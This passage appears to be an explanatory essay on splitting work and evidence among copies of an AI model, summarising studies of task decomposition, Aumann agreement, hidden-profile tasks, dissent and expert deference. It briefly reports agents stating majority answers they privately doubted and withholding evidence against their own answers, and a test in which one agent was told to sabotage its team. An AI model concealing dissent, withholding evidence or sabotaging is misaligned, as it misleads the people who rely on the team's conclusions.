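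A manager's plan can also be too detailed. In Cognition's system, a managing copy of Devin divides large jobs among other copies. Yan reports that managers tended to give overly specific orders, which caused problems when the managers didn't know the code well. Managers also assumed that the other copies knew what they did. A copy that discovered something important to the others didn't normally pass it on, which Yan attributes to a lack of training in situations that require it.

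An organiser can use the copies' answers to correct the subquestions. According to Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins*, the managing copy can read the full record of the other copies' work, see where they got stuck, and use this to divide up the next task better. In the Doom example, a manager that read both agents' records might have noticed the missing link. But the more of these records the manager reads, the less it benefits from a short context.

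### Can understanding be split up?

It may not be possible to divide a hard problem among copies who each see little of it if the right questions become clear only during the work. This is a central dispute about HCH, the tree of copies of Hugh. Both sides can agree that ordinary thinking also proceeds by subquestions, as when someone multiplies two numbers in parts. Sceptics argue that a person who thinks about a problem for years can ask an enormous number of questions, each shaped by the answers to earlier ones, while a copy of Hugh has time for only a few.

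The difference could be very large if understanding builds on itself. Suppose each answer improves a thinker's understanding by 10%, because it helps them ask a better question next. Their understanding would grow about sevenfold after 20 questions and about 190-million-fold after 200. Ten copies who each ask 20 questions in parallel would gain far less. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that understanding grows this way.

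A defender can reply that Hugh could ask other copies which question to ask next. The sceptics answer that a copy would have to understand the problem to know this, so finding the question may be about as hard as finding the answer. Hugh could also write down everything he has learned for the next copy, which would help, but a feel for a subject is hard to put into notes. Like Devin's copies, Hugh's may also leave out a discovery that matters to the whole problem because the discovery has little to do with the question they were given.

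Experiments with small teams partly support the sceptics. On everyday tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that SAIGE scored 71.8 when it chose how to split the work as it went along and 68.9 when it fixed the splits beforehand. On research reports, which are more alike, the difference was only 0.3 points. Letting subagents start subagents lowered the score on everyday tasks to 66.4 with one extra level and 63.2 with two. But the teams were limited to four agents in total, so these results are weak evidence about a tree with millions of copies.

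An early experiment by the research group EleutherAI suggests that deep trees are also difficult because more steps can go wrong. It used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to calculate functions defined in terms of other functions. The model split each calculation into smaller ones and combined the results. With one level of functions, it was right 22.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly. Its accuracy with splitting fell to 5.7% for two levels and 0.9% for three, compared with 0.6% and zero for direct answers. Splitting helped at each depth, but every step had to be right, and deeper problems had many more steps. A current model would make far fewer arithmetic mistakes and could go much deeper. A tree ten levels deep would still need either extremely reliable copies or some way to catch their errors before they reached the top.

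## Giving each copy different information

An organiser can also divide the evidence among the copies and ask them all the same question. The copies are otherwise identical, so differences in what they read are their only good reason to disagree. In experiments, dividing information produces different opinions, but teams often fail to make use of them. Teams usually do better when each copy reports both what it read and what it concluded.

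### Fingerprint examiners who reversed themselves

Background information can change how the same person judges the same evidence. After the Madrid bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly identified a fingerprint from a plastic bag linked to the attack as that of Brandon Mayfield, an American citizen. According to *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, three FBI experts and a court-appointed examiner for the defence confirmed the match, but nobody carried out a fully independent, blind re-examination. Spanish police later identified the print as another man's.

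*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. They were told to ignore this story and judge only the prints. Each pair actually came from a case in which that expert had declared a definite match about five years earlier.

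Only one expert declared a match again. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who had heard no story, confirmed all five matches.

The study was small and had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without a story. Some reversals would happen anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners reached a different conclusion about the same prints roughly 10% of the time. But if each of the five experts had a 10% chance of changing their mind, four or more would do so only about once in 2,000 such experiments. The story was also unusually suggestive, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary case details influence examiners.

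Forensic scientists have responded by controlling what examiners see and when. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that the review of the Mayfield case identified confirmation bias as one cause of the error. Recommendations for better methods followed. In a procedure called sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features, then sees the suspect's print, and receives any background information last. Recording the features first makes it harder to "find" a feature in a smudged print just because the suspect's print has it. In blind verification, a second examiner checks the prints without knowing what the first concluded. Laboratories have adopted these practices to varying degrees.

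An organiser can apply the same rules to copies. A copy of the analyst could estimate the leakage from the repair logs, record the estimate, and only then read the figure in the report. In a laboratory, a colleague may accidentally reveal information that should be withheld. The rules are easier to enforce with copies because a copy sees only what the organiser puts in its context.

These procedures hide information that shouldn't affect the judgement. Dividing up relevant evidence is harder to do well, because the team needs all of it in the end.

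### What two copies can learn from disagreeing

In theory, two copies with different evidence should be able to settle any disagreement by talking. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current opinions are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their opinions common knowledge by stating them face to face.

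The proof starts with all the situations that the copies' common knowledge leaves open. If the first copy would give a probability of 67% in every one of them, then the probability over all of them together is also 67%. The same reasoning applies to the second copy's figure. Since both copies started with the same probabilities, the two figures must be equal.

Suppose two copies of the analyst want to know whether the main under one street is failing. Before reading anything, both think it is 50% likely. The first copy reads the repair logs and finds many repairs, a result four times as likely if the main is failing as if it isn't. Her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. The second copy reads the survey, in which engineers found solid pipe walls. That finding is half as likely if the main is failing as if it isn't, so her odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%.

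If they tell each other only these percentages, each can infer how much the other's evidence changed the odds. The first copy knows that the second also started at 50%, so a report of 33% must mean the survey halved the odds. She halves her own odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is 67%. The second copy multiplies her odds by four and also gets 67%. Averaging their first opinions would have given 57%.

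Averaging does even worse when the evidence points the same way. If the survey had been as alarming as the logs, both copies would have said 80%, and the average would also be 80%. But two independent findings of that strength bring the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the engineers had instead based their survey on the repair logs, the second finding would add nothing and 80% would be right. The copies can't tell from the percentages alone whether the findings are independent.

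Sometimes the copies disagree because one of them lacks a fact. Suppose both read the logs, but the second also reads a note saying that a contractor's digger caused most of the repairs. The first copy estimates 80% and the second 50%. The second copy knows everything the first does, so the team should adopt the second copy's estimate. Averaging the estimates to 65% would give weight to an error that the second copy has already used the note to correct.

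A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value before it is tossed. Someone who has seen one toss come up heads should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Aumann notes that if neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, they may need to exchange revised opinions several times before they agree.

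Even then, they may agree on the wrong answer. Suppose a valve works only if two fittings have the same thread. One copy reads that the north fitting is metric, and the other reads that the south fitting is imperial. Each thinks a match is 50% likely, so they agree at once and have no reason to say more. If they had shared what they read, they would have known that the valve wouldn't work. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) mentions research on when reaching agreement by exchanging opinions leads to the same belief as pooling information.

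Copies meet one condition of Aumann's agreement theorem better than people do, because they start with the same beliefs. But *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the proof also assumes common knowledge that both agents start with the same beliefs and that both update by the rules of probability. A model that reads a message from "Agent 2" may not know that Agent 2 is a copy of itself.

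### Working backwards from a number

An experiment suggests that recent models rarely make the kind of deduction Aumann's argument relies on. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) had teams of four agents decide how many workers a business would need in three roles. The agents could all calculate the same starting figures from a shared brief, and each also received one private fact about the following week. Every agent knew that the others had private facts too.

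Suppose the brief implies ten workers. One agent knows of an order that needs two more, and another knows of an order that needs three more. They propose 12 and 13, but the right answer is 15. In principle, either agent could work this out from the proposals alone, by subtracting ten from the other's number and adding the difference to its own.

Gao tested three versions of Claude 5.5 and three of GPT-5.6, with only one model per team. A team succeeded if its median answer was within one worker of the right number in every role and its members' answers differed by no more than one worker. In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled.

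| What agents saw from one another | Successes on the first task, out of 240 | Successes on the harder task, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and explanations | 220 | 92 |
| Numbers only | 8 | 1 |
| Numbers and a fixed sentence with no facts | 0 | 0 |

The models almost never recovered the facts from the numbers, even over ten rounds. Gao asked for low reasoning effort, so the models might recover the facts more often with more reasoning.

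On the harder task, explanations were enough for only two of the six models, because a model still has to combine the facts correctly after they are shared. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 of its runs and Claude Opus in 38, but none of the others succeeded in more than 5.

### Facts that only help together

Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task. In this task, the facts everyone shares make a wrong choice look best, and the group can identify the right choice only by combining facts that members hold separately. A 2012 review of such studies, summarised by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew. Sunstein says people keep information to themselves because they defer to what others have already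 said and because they fear disapproval.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so West City and East Town look better.

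Each agent also knows one of four other facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. No single fact is decisive, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the last two together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by driveway. The agents don't know that they have been given different facts.

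Groups of copies of one model chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average across 15 models. A single copy with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best group, made of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies, scored 67%, 31 points below its score with all the facts.

The tasks were hard partly by design. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that it usually got right with all the facts and usually got wrong with only its own share. The small improvement from discussion is more informative. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, answering correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

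To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one version, an extra agent ended each round by summarising what the others had said. In another, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting. In a third, every agent had to start by disclosing everything it knew.

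| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With an agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclose everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly at sharing them. GPT-4.1 agents reached only 47% accuracy on three tasks even when told to share all their information, with the timing and wording left to them. Appointing one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

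Babu and colleagues added a controller that decides, after each message, which model speaks next and whether to ask for evidence, a clarification or a challenge. In tests with 12 models, teams with the controller sometimes did better than teams whose members all had every fact. The controller can require a lot of computation because it may try out every possible next step before choosing one.

### Keeping quiet about dissent and evidence

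An agent can also fail its team by withholding its opinion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often agents can do this before a team can no longer recover from a wrong majority. Let c be the fraction of the time that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. Let a be the fraction of those times that it also adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the rate at which agents who see dissent switch to the right answer, minus the rate at which they switch away from it.

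Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Those who stay quiet lose members to the majority at a rate of c × a, and those who speak up win members at a rate of (1 − c) × γ. The correct minority grows only if the gains exceed the losses, which happens when c is below

critical rate = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, for example, the critical rate is about 55%, so a team can recover if agents who disagree with the majority speak up at least that often.

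Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for a private answer alongside its public one. On three of four sets of tasks, including HiddenBench, teams gained less from discussion the further c was above their critical rate. On the fourth, the relationship was unclear. Agents spoke up more when told to answer honestly and less when told to value cohesion.

Reasoning models spoke up more than the others, but they also quickly adopted the majority's answer in private, which lowered their critical rate. They tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion. The agents could share at most one clue per round in a fixed format, so they might behave differently in an open conversation.

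Forcing agents to state their real opinions made discussion more useful only for teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The other three models in that test already said in public what they answered in private, and stating an honest opinion doesn't help much if the evidence that would correct it stays hidden.

### Meeting the expert halfway

Even when a team knows that one member is better informed, it may not follow that member's advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to do a classic exercise, ranking 15 items by their usefulness to people stranded on the Moon. One agent in each team received NASA's explanation of how useful each item was. Some teams were four copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, so the expert differed from its teammates only in what it had read. Other teams mixed the two models.

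On average, the teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's. When the researchers told the teams who the expert was, the extra error was 82%. On a similar exercise about a shipwreck, it was 56% when teams weren't told who the expert was and 59% when they were. Naming the expert seemed to help only on a task about choosing a student president, where the extra error fell from 99% to 74%, and that difference could be due to chance. Earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

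The transcripts suggest that the other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the Moon's sunlit side in spacesuits that controlled their temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument and proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse compared with their expert, and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. These are only correlations, but they fit the finding that teams of eight fell further behind the expert than teams of two.

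In the example of the contractor's digger, one copy knows something the others don't, and averaging only dilutes that knowledge. Reporting evidence doesn't help if the listeners still average the answers, as they did in the Moon exercise after the expert gave its reasons.

Compromise has the advantage of limiting the harm one agent can do. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly suffered. A team that defers to whoever claims to know best would be easier to mislead. An organiser can lower this risk by asking the expert to quote its source, so that the others can defer to the document instead of the speaker.

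Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and stronger models may defer more readily. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different and often newer models on difficult benchmark questions. On the hardest set, a team that was told which member had the most expertise on each question got 36% right, while its best single member got 29%. The team could have reached 47.5% by following a member who was right whenever it had one.

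### When dividing the evidence pays

On HiddenBench, one copy with all the facts did far better than a group that had to pool them. So if the evidence fits comfortably in one context, dividing it needs a special reason. One possible reason is that a single misleading document can sway every copy that reads it.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, which forecast real events from up to 20 documents per question. In the divided version, all three copies read the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, and each also read a third of the rest. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities, and forecast again. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

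| What the copies read and exchanged | 250 questions from the betting site Polymarket | 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Different documents, arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

On the Polymarket questions, all of the improvement came from hiding the probabilities, and dividing the documents added nothing measurable. On FutureX, nearly all of the improvement came from dividing the documents. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ. However, the documents made the copies disagree. At temperature zero, where there is little sampling noise, the copies kept 72% of their usual disagreement in the first round.

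The researchers' theory shows why the benefit depends on the models' weaknesses. In one version, each document has an independent random error, and a copy's error is the average of the errors in the documents it reads. If three copies share ten of 20 documents and divide the other ten equally, the average of their forecasts has 1/16 of the error variance of a single document. One copy that read all 20 and weighed them equally would do better, at 1/20. This agrees with Good's theorem that an ideal reasoner should never expect to do worse by seeing more information. Dividing the documents can help only if real copies weigh a full set badly or can't read it all.

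How much the copies need to tell one another depends on how their evidence combines. On the Polymarket questions, copies with different documents did nearly as well when they exchanged only probabilities (0.1687) or didn't communicate at all (0.1698), probably because many documents bore weakly on the same question and averaging could balance them. In Gao's staffing task, the facts had to be added up, so an average of the proposals fell short. In the evacuation task, the facts were meaningful only in combination, so a vote among uninformed agents confirmed the wrong choice.

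An organiser usually doesn't know in advance which kind of evidence the copies will find, so it is safer to have each copy write down its conclusion and the facts behind it, with their sources, before it sees the others' reports. This keeps the first readings independent and prevents the information cascades that start when copies see earlier votes. Another copy can then read all the reports and work out what the facts imply together. In the example of the two threads, that copy would see at once that the fittings don't match.

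Each copy may find it hard to decide what to include in its report. A copy that knows only that the river is just below the bridge might reasonably take this as good news and leave it out. The organiser can ask for every fact that might be relevant, but then the reports grow longer, and the copy that combines them may end up with the long context the organiser was trying to avoid.
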